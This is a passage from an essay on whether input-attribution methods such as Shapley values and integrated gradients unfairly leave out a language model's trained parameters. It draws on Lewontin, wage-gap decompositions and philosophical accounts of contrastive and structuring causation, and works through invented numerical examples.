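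This shows that Lewontin was wrong if he meant that no consistent rule can produce numbers. It doesn't show that the numbers measure anything about the causes, since the argument for an equal split treats the players as interchangeable, and prompts and training differ in ways that someone might think relevant. For example, training comes first, and if we allow only that order, the input gets the whole interaction, for a total of 4 to training's 1.5. Timing is a poor reason to divide the credit this way, because mortar has to be mixed before bricks can be laid, yet mixing it is no less necessary to the wall.

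A more serious problem is that "half" depends on how we count the players. Suppose the interaction of 10 in the "Paris" example disappears completely if training or any of the five words is left out. Training gets 5 of the 10 if the whole prompt is one player, but 1.67 if each word is a player, because there are then six players. If we keep the prompt whole and divide training into two necessary stages, the prompt's share falls to 3.33. An analyst can insist on exactly two players, but symmetry can't justify that choice because it applies only once the players are chosen.

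The Shapley shares also resemble the method Lewontin criticised. Analysis of variance measures how far genes and environment move an individual's height from the population's average, rather than dividing the height itself between them. In the first table, the outputs average 3.75 on the actual input and 1.25 on the baseline input, and the difference of 2.5 is exactly the input's Shapley share. The outputs average 4 for the trained model and 1 for the initial model, and the difference of 3 is training's share.

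Lewontin objects that such averages depend on which combinations are common. He draws two genotypes, one that grows taller in the cold and one that grows taller in the heat. If most of the population lives in the cold, the analysis shows a strong effect of genes, although neither genotype is taller over the whole range. The averages in the table also depend on the weights. The input adds 4 in the trained model and 1 in the initial model, so its average effect would be 3.7 if nine cases in ten used the trained model. Shapley values give each model a weight of one half, which does not describe any actual population of models.

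### The same arithmetic in wage gaps

Economists meet this problem when they ask why one group earns more than another. Jann (2008), in *The Blinder–Oaxaca decomposition for linear regression models*, describes the usual approach. A regression for each group predicts wages from characteristics such as education and experience. The groups can differ in their average characteristics, X, and in their coefficients, β, which show how much each characteristic pays. The gap between groups A and B is then

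(X_A − X_B)·β_B + X_B·(β_A − β_B) + (X_A − X_B)·(β_A − β_B)

These terms are the effect of characteristics, the effect of coefficients and the interaction. If group A is the trained model on the actual input and group B is the initial model on the baseline, the terms are 1, 1.5 and 3. Jann also gives the formula from group A's side, which uses β_A in the first term and X_A in the second, and subtracts the interaction. This gives 4 + 4.5 − 3 = 5.5. Integrated gradients gives the credit of 4 and the training-path method gives the 4.5. Both credits include the interaction, so subtracting it once removes the double counting.

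Many studies want only two parts, one that characteristics explain and one that they don't. They must therefore choose a reference coefficient for valuing the difference in characteristics. Applied to the same numbers, some of the options that Jann lists give:

| Reference coefficient | Explained by characteristics | Unexplained |
|---|---|---|
| Group B's, 0.5 | 1 | 4.5 |
| Group A's, 2 | 4 | 1.5 |
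| Simple average, 1.25 | 2.5 | 3 |
| Average weighted by group size, if A is nine times as large, 1.85 | 3.7 | 1.8 |

The simple average reproduces the Shapley shares. For wages, there can be a reason to prefer one row. If employers underpay women but don't overpay men, the men's coefficients show what everyone would earn without discrimination. If employers underpay one group and overpay the other, a value in between makes more sense. No comparable argument supports a w of 1.25, which the model passed through on its way from 0.5 to 2.

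Another problem arises when the unexplained part is split between the intercepts, which apply to everyone in a group, and the coefficients of particular characteristics. Jann shows that the split depends on where each characteristic has its zero point. The model f = w·x has no intercept, so the 1.5 that training adds on the baseline comes entirely from the slope. But if we measure the input as its distance from the baseline, z = x − 1, the same model becomes f = w + w·z. On the baseline, z is 0, so the entire 1.5 comes from the intercept.

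The choice of reference category has the same effect for categorical characteristics. Suppose people in group A earn 20 an hour in cities and 15 elsewhere, people in group B earn 16 and 14, and half of group B lives in cities. At group B's mix of locations, the unexplained gap is 2.5.

| Reference category | From intercepts | From location coefficients | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside cities | 1 | 1.5 | 2.5 |
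| Cities | 4 | −1.5 | 2.5 |

The intercept is the predicted wage for someone in the reference category, much as the baseline output is the model's output on a reference prompt. Both depend on which reference is chosen. An estimate of how much training changed the model "regardless of the prompt" therefore still depends on the reference prompt. A blank prompt gave 1.6, while a prompt with only "France" missing gave 6.6.

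The method is also called the Kitagawa–Oaxaca–Blinder decomposition. Kröger and Hartmann (2021), in *Extending the Kitagawa–Oaxaca–Blinder decomposition approach to panel data*, say it splits group differences into endowments (the characteristics), coefficients and interactions. But Oaxaca and Sierminska (2025), in *Oaxaca-Blinder meets Kitagawa*, point out that Kitagawa's method, popular in demography, coincides with the economists' method only in special circumstances.

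### Data distributions as players

Some machine-learning researchers already use Shapley values with players other than features. *Why did the Model Fail?* (Zhang, Singh and colleagues, 2023) uses them to explain why a model performs worse in a new setting, such as a different hospital. The players are the distributions that generate the data, for example the distribution of one variable given another. The value of a group of players is the change in performance when only those distributions switch from the old setting to the new one.

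Performance figures alone can't determine which shift should get the credit. Suppose a model predicts Y from X and its performance drops. If Y influences X and the distribution of Y has shifted, the drop should be credited to the shift in Y. If X influences Y and the distribution of X has shifted, it should be credited to the shift in X. The drop can be identical in both cases, so the analyst needs to know what could have changed separately.

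*SHAPSHIFT* (Bewley, Amoukou and colleagues, 2026) explains shifts in a model's average prediction and faces a similar restriction. A bank might want to credit a rise in predicted loan approvals to changes in the proportions of different kinds of applicants. These proportions must add to 1, so changing one forces at least one other to change. *SHAPSHIFT* therefore uses conditional proportions, such as the share of applicants who have jobs and the share of those with jobs who earn less than $50,000, because each can change while the others stay the same.

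The choice of players still affects how much of the shift can be explained. Bewley and colleagues took the players from single decision trees in a forest of 100 that predicted whether breast tumours were malignant. The unexplained part ranged from 0.4 to 31.2 percent of the total shift, depending on the tree.

Prompts and parameters can be changed separately, because anyone with both the initial and the trained model can run either one on either prompt. But both of these methods vary only the data and keep the trained model fixed, so its parameters receive no share of the credit.

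### Strength without shares

Northcott offers a way to assign numbers without dividing anything. Northcott (2006), in *Causal efficacy and the analysis of variance*, defines the strength of a cause as the effect when the cause is present minus the effect with a stated alternative in its place, keeping background conditions appropriately constant. Northcott (2008), in *Can ANOVA Measure Causal Strength?*, gives a short form:

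E(C₁ & W) − E(C₀ & W)

E is the level of the effect, C₁ is the actual cause, C₀ is the alternative and W is the background. If C₁ is the actual input, C₀ is the baseline input and W is the trained model, the strength is 4, which is the input's credit from integrated gradients. If the parameters are the cause and the actual input is the background, the strength is 4.5, which is training's credit. Both strengths are correct, and the definition doesn't require them to add up to 5.5.

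Northcott applies the definition to a corn plant 145 cm tall. Without genes there would be no plant, and without a suitable environment it would not grow, so each has a strength of 145 cm. He considers the objection that each should get only half, since the two strengths otherwise add up to more than the plant's height. He replies that their joint strength, compared with a case where both are absent, is also 145 cm, so no calculated strength exceeds the total effect. This last claim fails when causes oppose each other. If one cause adds 5 and another takes away 3, their joint strength is 2, but the first cause's strength is 5. His main reply still holds, because the strengths are not shares and so need not add up to the total effect.

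Causes that look equal when compared with one alternative can differ when compared with another. The plant received the best of three fertilisers and came from the best of three strains. Its fertiliser added 45 cm compared with the average for the other two fertilisers, and its genes added 7.5 cm compared with the average for the other two strains. Northcott uses this to reject Sober's conclusion that different sciences apportion responsibility differently. On his account, physics and biology use the same definition with different alternatives.

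A cause's strength also depends on the alternative it is compared with. In an example from Sober, Holmes shoots Moriarty dead, and Watson would have fired if Holmes had not. If Moriarty's death counts as 1 and his survival as 0, Holmes's shot has a strength of 1 compared with nobody shooting, but 0 compared with Watson shooting, because Moriarty dies either way.

Northcott therefore rejects Lewontin's claim that individual cases allow no quantitative answer, but he accepts that no single apportionment is correct. He also describes a version that divides a cause's strength by the total level of the effect. For the output of 6, this gives the input 67 percent and training 75 percent. These percentages add up to 142, so they cannot be shares of a whole.

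The choice of baseline can even change which of the two causes ranks as stronger. With a baseline input of 1, training has a strength of 4.5 and the input has a strength of 4. With a baseline of 0, the input's strength rises to 6, while training's stays at 4.5.

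## Bias, or an answer to a different causal question

Input attribution compares the prompt with an alternative but holds the parameters fixed. Whether leaving them out is a bias depends on what the method should measure, because a biased measurement is one that errs systematically relative to a target quantity. A bathroom scale that always reads 2 kg too high is biased about weight but not about height, which it doesn't measure.

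In the earlier example f = w·x, where training raised w from 0.5 to 2, integrated gradients credits the input with 4. This is correct if the target is the input's effect in the trained model.

If the target is the effect of training on this input, the right answer is 4.5, and integrated gradients gives no figure for it. A reader who takes the missing figure for zero is wrong by 4.5, and would make the same kind of mistake about any model, however much it had learned. That error is systematic, but it comes from the reader's assumption of zero rather than from the method's output.

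### Setting an input and observing it

An attribution can also be biased about the inputs themselves. Janzing and colleagues describe a model with two inputs that returns the first, f(x₁, x₂) = x₁. In the data, the two inputs are always equal, and they are 0 or 1 equally often. For the input (1, 1), the output is 1 and the average output is 0.5, so the attribution has a difference of 0.5 to divide between the inputs.

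There are two ways to fill in the absent features when calculating Shapley values. The first, used in the theory behind SHAP, is to average over the cases that match the features present. If we observe x₂ = 1, we can infer that x₁ = 1 too, so the expected output is 1. The second is to set x₂ to 1 and draw x₁ from its usual distribution, as if the two were independent.

| Features present | Output after observing them | Output after setting them |
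|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| x₁ = 1 | 1 | 1 |
| x₂ = 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |
| Shapley value of x₁ | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Shapley value of x₂ | 0.25 | 0 |

The model ignores x₂, so crediting it with 0.25 is an error if attribution is meant to measure how the inputs affect the output. Janzing and colleagues therefore argue for setting the inputs, so that an attribution describes interventions on the algorithm. SHAP's software already did this as an approximation to its theory, and they consider the approximation right and the theory wrong. On linear models, they report smaller errors for the version that sets the inputs. This result illustrates their argument more than it independently supports it, because their formula for the correct attributions already assumes that the other inputs stay unchanged.

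Their reading distinguishes a feature of the world from the algorithm's input value. The credit assigned to "France" describes the effect of changing that word in the prompt, not what made Paris the capital.

Sarpong and Commey seem to disagree. They hold that gradient-based methods compute associations, which become causal only under further assumptions about how the data arose. But they too describe replacing absent features with reference values as an intervention, so much of the conflict is about whether the change happens in the world or only in the model's input. If an applicant's income rose, her savings might rise as well, and a bank's model would receive several new inputs. An attribution that changes only the income field doesn't predict the model's output in that case. Anyone can change one word of a prompt and leave the others alone, so Janzing and colleagues' reading fits language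 models well.

Janzing and colleagues argue that the inputs are causes of the output, which is compatible with the parameters being causes too. We can intervene on a parameter by overwriting it and rerunning the model. They have no variable for it because they treat the parameters as part of the function f.

### The argument for bias

Someone who considers the missing credit a bias could argue as follows:

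1. Users ask why the model gave this output.
2. The trained parameters are among the causes of the output.
3. Analysts present the attributions as a complete account of it.
4. The account therefore misleads users by leaving the parameters out.

The claim that parameters are causes is easy to defend. Mackie (1965), in *Causes and Conditions*, considers a house fire that experts blame on a short circuit. The short circuit was an indispensable part of a set of conditions that together were sufficient for the fire, including flammable material nearby and no working sprinkler. It was not sufficient by itself, and it was not necessary, since an overturned oil stove could have started a fire too. Mackie thinks people often mean this kind of condition when they call something a cause.

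The prompt "The capital of France is" and the parameters θ both meet Mackie's conditions. Together with the software that runs the model, they are sufficient to produce "Paris", but neither is sufficient alone. Other prompts and other models could also have produced "Paris". A factor either meets these conditions or doesn't, so we can't use them to judge whether the prompt or the parameters mattered more.

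What users ask is less clear. Schaffer, in *Causal Contextualism*, points out that someone who asks "Why did John kiss Mary?" may want to know why he kissed her instead of shaking her hand, or why he kissed her and not somebody else. John's boldness may be an answer to the first question but not the second. Similarly, a user who asks "Why did the model answer 'Paris'?" may want to know why it named this city and not Rome, or why it got the answer right when an older model failed.

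Janzing and colleagues remark that asking how responsible each input is makes sense only once we specify what the input should be instead. That is true, but specifying another input already limits the answer to inputs. A developer who finds a false answer may want to know whether to rewrite the prompt or retrain the model, and an attribution that covers only the prompt doesn't address retraining.

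The weakest premise is that analysts present attributions as a complete account, although the name "completeness" may give that impression. Sarpong and Commey define attribution narrowly, as dividing one prediction into contributions from features, and use "explanation" for a broader category that includes examples and rules. They also argue that every attribution method relies on assumptions, so a heatmap should come with the assumptions behind it.

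Sarpong and Commey organise their survey around five choices about how a method handles features: what it means for a feature to be absent, which reference input to use, which path to follow, which changes to the input count as small, and what quantity to pass back through the network. The choice to credit only features is not among them, so an analyst could report all five and still leave readers unaware that the parameters were never candidates for credit.

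The argument is therefore an objection to presenting the shares as an account of the whole output, as some explanations of integrated gradients do. It doesn't show that the shares are wrong.

### The reply

A defender of input attribution can answer with an argument about the target:

1. The target is the effect of replacing the baseline with this prompt in this model.
2. The parameters are the same with the baseline and with the prompt.
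3. Something that stays the same cannot explain the difference.
4. Leaving out the parameters is therefore correct.

Philosophers who treat causation as contrastive would recognise this form of argument. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Metaphysics of Causation* describes versions of their view that add an alternative to the cause, to the effect, or to both. Schaffer defends the version with both, in which "c rather than c* causes e rather than e*". Roughly, this claim is true if e* would have happened had c* happened.

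In one of his examples, a railway switch has three settings. "Broken" leads to a derailment, "local" to a slow arrival and "express" to a fast one. Someone sets it to "local" and the passengers arrive. The setting caused them to arrive if the alternative was "broken", but not if it was "express", because they would have arrived either way. Compared with "express", it caused them to arrive slowly instead of quickly.

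The contrastive claim for the earlier five-word prompt, with its invented numbers, is that this prompt rather than a blank one caused "Paris" to have a log-probability of −0.2 rather than −10.2. The analyst chooses the alternative prompt, and running the model on it gives the alternative output. This avoids a problem that Schaffer admits he cannot solve for ordinary speech. If a king eats soup and dies, and people wonder whether the two are connected, nothing in the conversation establishes what he might have eaten instead or what else might have happened to him.

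Raising an answer's score is different from causing that answer to beat another. With only "France" blanked out, "Paris" had a log-probability of −5.2 and "Rome" had −5.7. Adding "France" raised the score for "Paris" by 5, but "Paris" was already ahead of "Rome". By Schaffer's test, then, having "France" rather than a blank did not cause "Paris" to beat "Rome", though having "France" rather than "Italy" presumably did.

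### Testing the reply

Completeness already refers to the defender's target, so the defender did not invent it after the fact. But this target fits the total attribution better than it fits a single word's share. Shapley values average over partial prompts, and integrated gradients average over blends of two prompts, so a word's share is not the effect of one replacement that a user might have made.

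Averaging over several baselines makes the causal question harder to state. Weber and De Bal quote an earlier definition by Schaffer that allows sets of alternatives to the cause and the effect. *Causation and contrast classes* argues that causation is then well defined only in uniform cases, where either all or none of the alternative causes are related in the right way to the alternative effects. Suppose the baselines are "The capital of Italy is" and "France's capital city is". The first would have changed the answer, but the second would not. The analyst can still average the two differences in score, but on this view there is no fact about whether the original prompt, rather than these two, caused the answer "Paris".

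The parameters have the same values with either prompt, but the model uses them differently because different words select different rows of the embedding matrix and activate different neurons. These differences follow from the change in the prompt, so they don't give the parameters a separate role in the contrast.

Mackie supports the premise that something constant cannot explain a difference. He holds that a causal claim is relative to a causal field, the range of cases within which we look for a difference. Exposure to radiation may explain why a man developed skin cancer now and not earlier in his life, but it cannot explain why he developed it when other men with the same exposure did not, because everyone in that field was exposed.

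In input attribution, the field is one trained model running on different prompts, so it always includes the parameters θ. In the method that follows the training path, the field always includes the prompt. Mackie considers it generally arbitrary whether we treat something as part of the field or as a possible cause, but he insists that we cannot do both at once. The parameters are therefore in the field only because the analyst put them there, and a calculation that doesn't treat them as a possible cause can't show that they had no effect.

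Some philosophers would say that the constant factors are still causes, just not worth mentioning. Schaffer attributes a view like this to David Lewis, for whom lightning and oxygen are equally causes of a forest fire. Schaffer argues that this doesn't explain how people talk. Forest rangers deny that oxygen caused the fire, rather than accepting it as true but irrelevant. Adding that lightning also played a role doesn't make the claim sound any better. But visitors from a planet without oxygen could reasonably say that oxygen caused the fire.

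Schaffer does not consider these arguments decisive, and they rest on judgments about how sentences sound. For a language model, those judgments are mixed. When someone compares two prompts, "the parameters did not cause the answer to change" is plainly true, but "the parameters did not cause the answer" still sounds false. The reply therefore justifies leaving parameters out of an explanation of why two outputs differ, but not out of an explanation of the output itself.

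### Triggering and structuring causes

Dretske (2004), in *Psychological vs. biological explanations of behavior*, distinguishes two kinds of cause that seem to match prompts and training. A triggering cause comes before an effect and regularly leads to it. A structuring cause makes the triggering cause have that effect. When a cursor moves, the movement of the mouse is the triggering cause, and the computer's hardware and programming are the structuring causes.

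Lockery and Stich (1989), in *Prospects for Animal Models of Mental Representation*, illustrate the distinction with a thermostat that opens a friend's garage door on a warm day. The rising temperature bends a metal strip and closes a circuit, which explains why the door opens at that moment but not why the thermostat controls the door instead of the furnace. The friend may have wired it that way to cool the house, or as a joke.

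Their other example, which is closer to machine learning, is a rat that gets food if it presses a lever while a light is on. At first, the rat's internal response to the light has no effect on its paw, but after enough rewards that response makes it press the lever. The light triggers each press, and the history of rewards explains why the light has this effect. Similarly, a prompt triggers an answer, and training explains why the prompt leads to that answer and not another.

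The comparison fits less well when we ask whether the structuring cause is the training or the parameters. Ludwig (1993), in *Dretske on Explaining Behavior*, describes the structuring cause of a thermostat's behaviour as the installer's past actions. The wiring is the condition those actions produced. By this account, training is the structuring cause and θ is its result, although Dretske counts the programming itself as a structuring cause in his mouse example.

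The difference would matter if a random initialisation happened to produce exactly θ. That model would have the same outputs and input attributions as the trained one. Its parameters would still be causes of its answers, but it would have no training to credit. Ludwig uses a similar case against Dretske. If someone had come into existence five minutes ago, we could still explain their actions by their beliefs and desires, even though they had no history of learning.

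Ludwig also objects that a belief has no fixed effect on behaviour. If you believe someone has insulted you, you may do nothing, return the insult or plan revenge, depending on what else you believe and want. Similarly, the word "France" leads to "Paris" when it follows "The capital of" but not when it follows "The currency of". Training produced a model in which the effect of each word depends on the others, so it can't simply have wired "France" to "Paris" as the friend wired the thermostat to the garage door.

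Part of a prompt can itself be a structuring cause. If the prompt begins with "Answer in Italian", then "France" leads to "Parigi" instead of "Paris", because the instruction changes what the later word triggers. Ludwig notes that something is a structuring cause only relative to a particular effect and a background condition, and that it is also the triggering cause of that condition. Input attribution scores the instruction and "France" on the same scale, without indicating their different roles.

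*Can mental representations be triggering causes?* (2003) reports another common complaint, that Dretske explained why a type of mental state causes a type of movement, when people wanted to know how the state's content matters in each single case. The training-path method assigns training examples credit for a single output, so we can't use this distinction to argue that training explains only general patterns and doesn't compete with an attribution for that output.

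Ludwig mainly criticizes Dretske's theory of how beliefs explain actions, and he accepts that thermostats have structuring causes. He points out that a structuring cause and a triggering cause produce the same effect. Calling the prompt a trigger therefore describes how it contributes to the answer, and gives no reason to treat training as less of a cause.

### One prompt, two models

Suppose two models receive the prompt "The capital of France is" and only one answers "Paris". The prompt is the same in both cases, like the radiation in Mackie's example, so the reason only one answered "Paris" has to lie in the models.

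Input attribution cannot answer this question, even if we apply it to both models. With invented numbers:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Log-probability of "Paris", blank prompt | −10.2 | −13.2 |
| Log-probability of "Paris", full prompt | −0.2 | −3.2 |
| Sum of the attributions | 10 | 10 |

Model A gives "Paris" a probability of about 82 percent, and model B about 4 percent. Yet the prompt raises the log-probability by 10 in both, so the five words could receive the same shares in each. The difference in probability comes entirely from the models' baseline outputs.

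If both models divide text into the same tokens, we can subtract one model's attributions from the other's. These differences explain why the models' outputs differ more, or less, on this prompt than on the baseline. Here they sum to 0, because the outputs differ by 3 on both. To explain the 3, we would need to compare the models' parameters or how they were trained.

### One model, before and after an edit

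Now suppose someone edits a model's weights so that it gives "Rome" as the capital of France. Explaining why the answer changed means comparing the edited weights with the original ones on the same prompt. The edit is also the clearest example of a structuring cause, because it is a single event that changes what the prompt leads to.

The table shows invented logits for "Rome" with two possible edits. The baseline replaces only "France".

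| | "France" blank | Full prompt | Credit to "France" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 4 | 3 | −1 |
| After an edit that affects only prompts with "France" | 4 | 9 | 5 |
| After an edit that affects every prompt | 10 | 9 | −1 |

Each edit raises the logit on the full prompt by 6. When the edit affects only prompts with "France", the credit to "France" also rises by 6, so comparing the attributions before and after the edit shows which word the model now responds to differently. When the edit affects every prompt, the attribution stays the same, so the comparison can't detect the edit.

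Even in the favourable case, a single attribution of the edited model would only show that "France" raises the score for "Rome". This is correct and would help an engineer notice that something is wrong with the model's response to "France". But it doesn't distinguish an edit from an error that the model learned in training, and it gives no credit to the edit or the edited weights.

### The same answer to every prompt

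A model that gives the same scores after every prompt poses the opposite problem. Asking why it answered this prompt differently from the baseline assumes a difference that doesn't exist. The case is like Schaffer's railway switch if every setting led to the same station. Every word correctly receives a credit of 0.

We could instead ask why the model gives this answer and not another. Changing the prompt doesn't change the answer, so only changing the model could. Input attribution can't identify which change to the model would do so, but its zero scores and a large baseline output suggest that the explanation is not in the prompt.

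Zeros from one prompt don't prove that the model ignores all prompts. A word also gets 0 if it is the same in the baseline, or if positive and negative slopes cancel along the line from the baseline to the prompt. An analyst would have to try other prompts and baselines to find out.

### How a correct calculation becomes a false claim

In all these cases, the numbers can be correct, and the error is in what someone concludes from them. In the running example, it would be correct to say that replacing a blank prompt with these five words raised this model's log-probability of "Paris" from −10.2 to −0.2, and that the shares divide this rise of 10.

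Leaving out the baseline output turns this into the claim that the shares add up to the output. The mistake is easy to spot with log-probabilities, since shares that sum to 10 can't add up to an output of −0.2.

Rescaling the shares to total 100 percent makes the claim stronger. 40 percent of the rise from a blank prompt is then presented as 40 percent of the answer, and the total implies that nothing else contributed.

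The most serious error is to conclude that the prompt rather than training is responsible for the answer. In Schaffer's formula, "rather than" introduces an alternative that did not happen, such as a different prompt. Training did happen, and the attribution never compared the trained model with an untrained one. Because the prompt and training interact, we also can't assume that more credit for one means less for the other.

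People can say things like this truthfully when the context is clear. Schaffer describes a car accident in which a detective blames a drunk driver and denies that the poor road caused it, while a road engineer blames the road. Schaffer thinks both may be right because they are interested in different alternatives. Likewise, an engineer testing prompts can truthfully say that the problem was a word in the prompt and not the model. The statement becomes false if someone repeats it where the model itself is in question.

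Suppose a company's chatbot gives a user dangerous advice, and the company produces a heatmap that gives the user's words all the credit. The heatmap supports the claim that different words would have led to different scores, but not that the company's training had no part in the advice. To test that, an investigator would have to keep the user's words and change the model, for example by running the same prompt on a version from before the company fine-tuned it. If that version gives safe advice, then fine-tuning made the difference, even though every number in the heatmap is correct.
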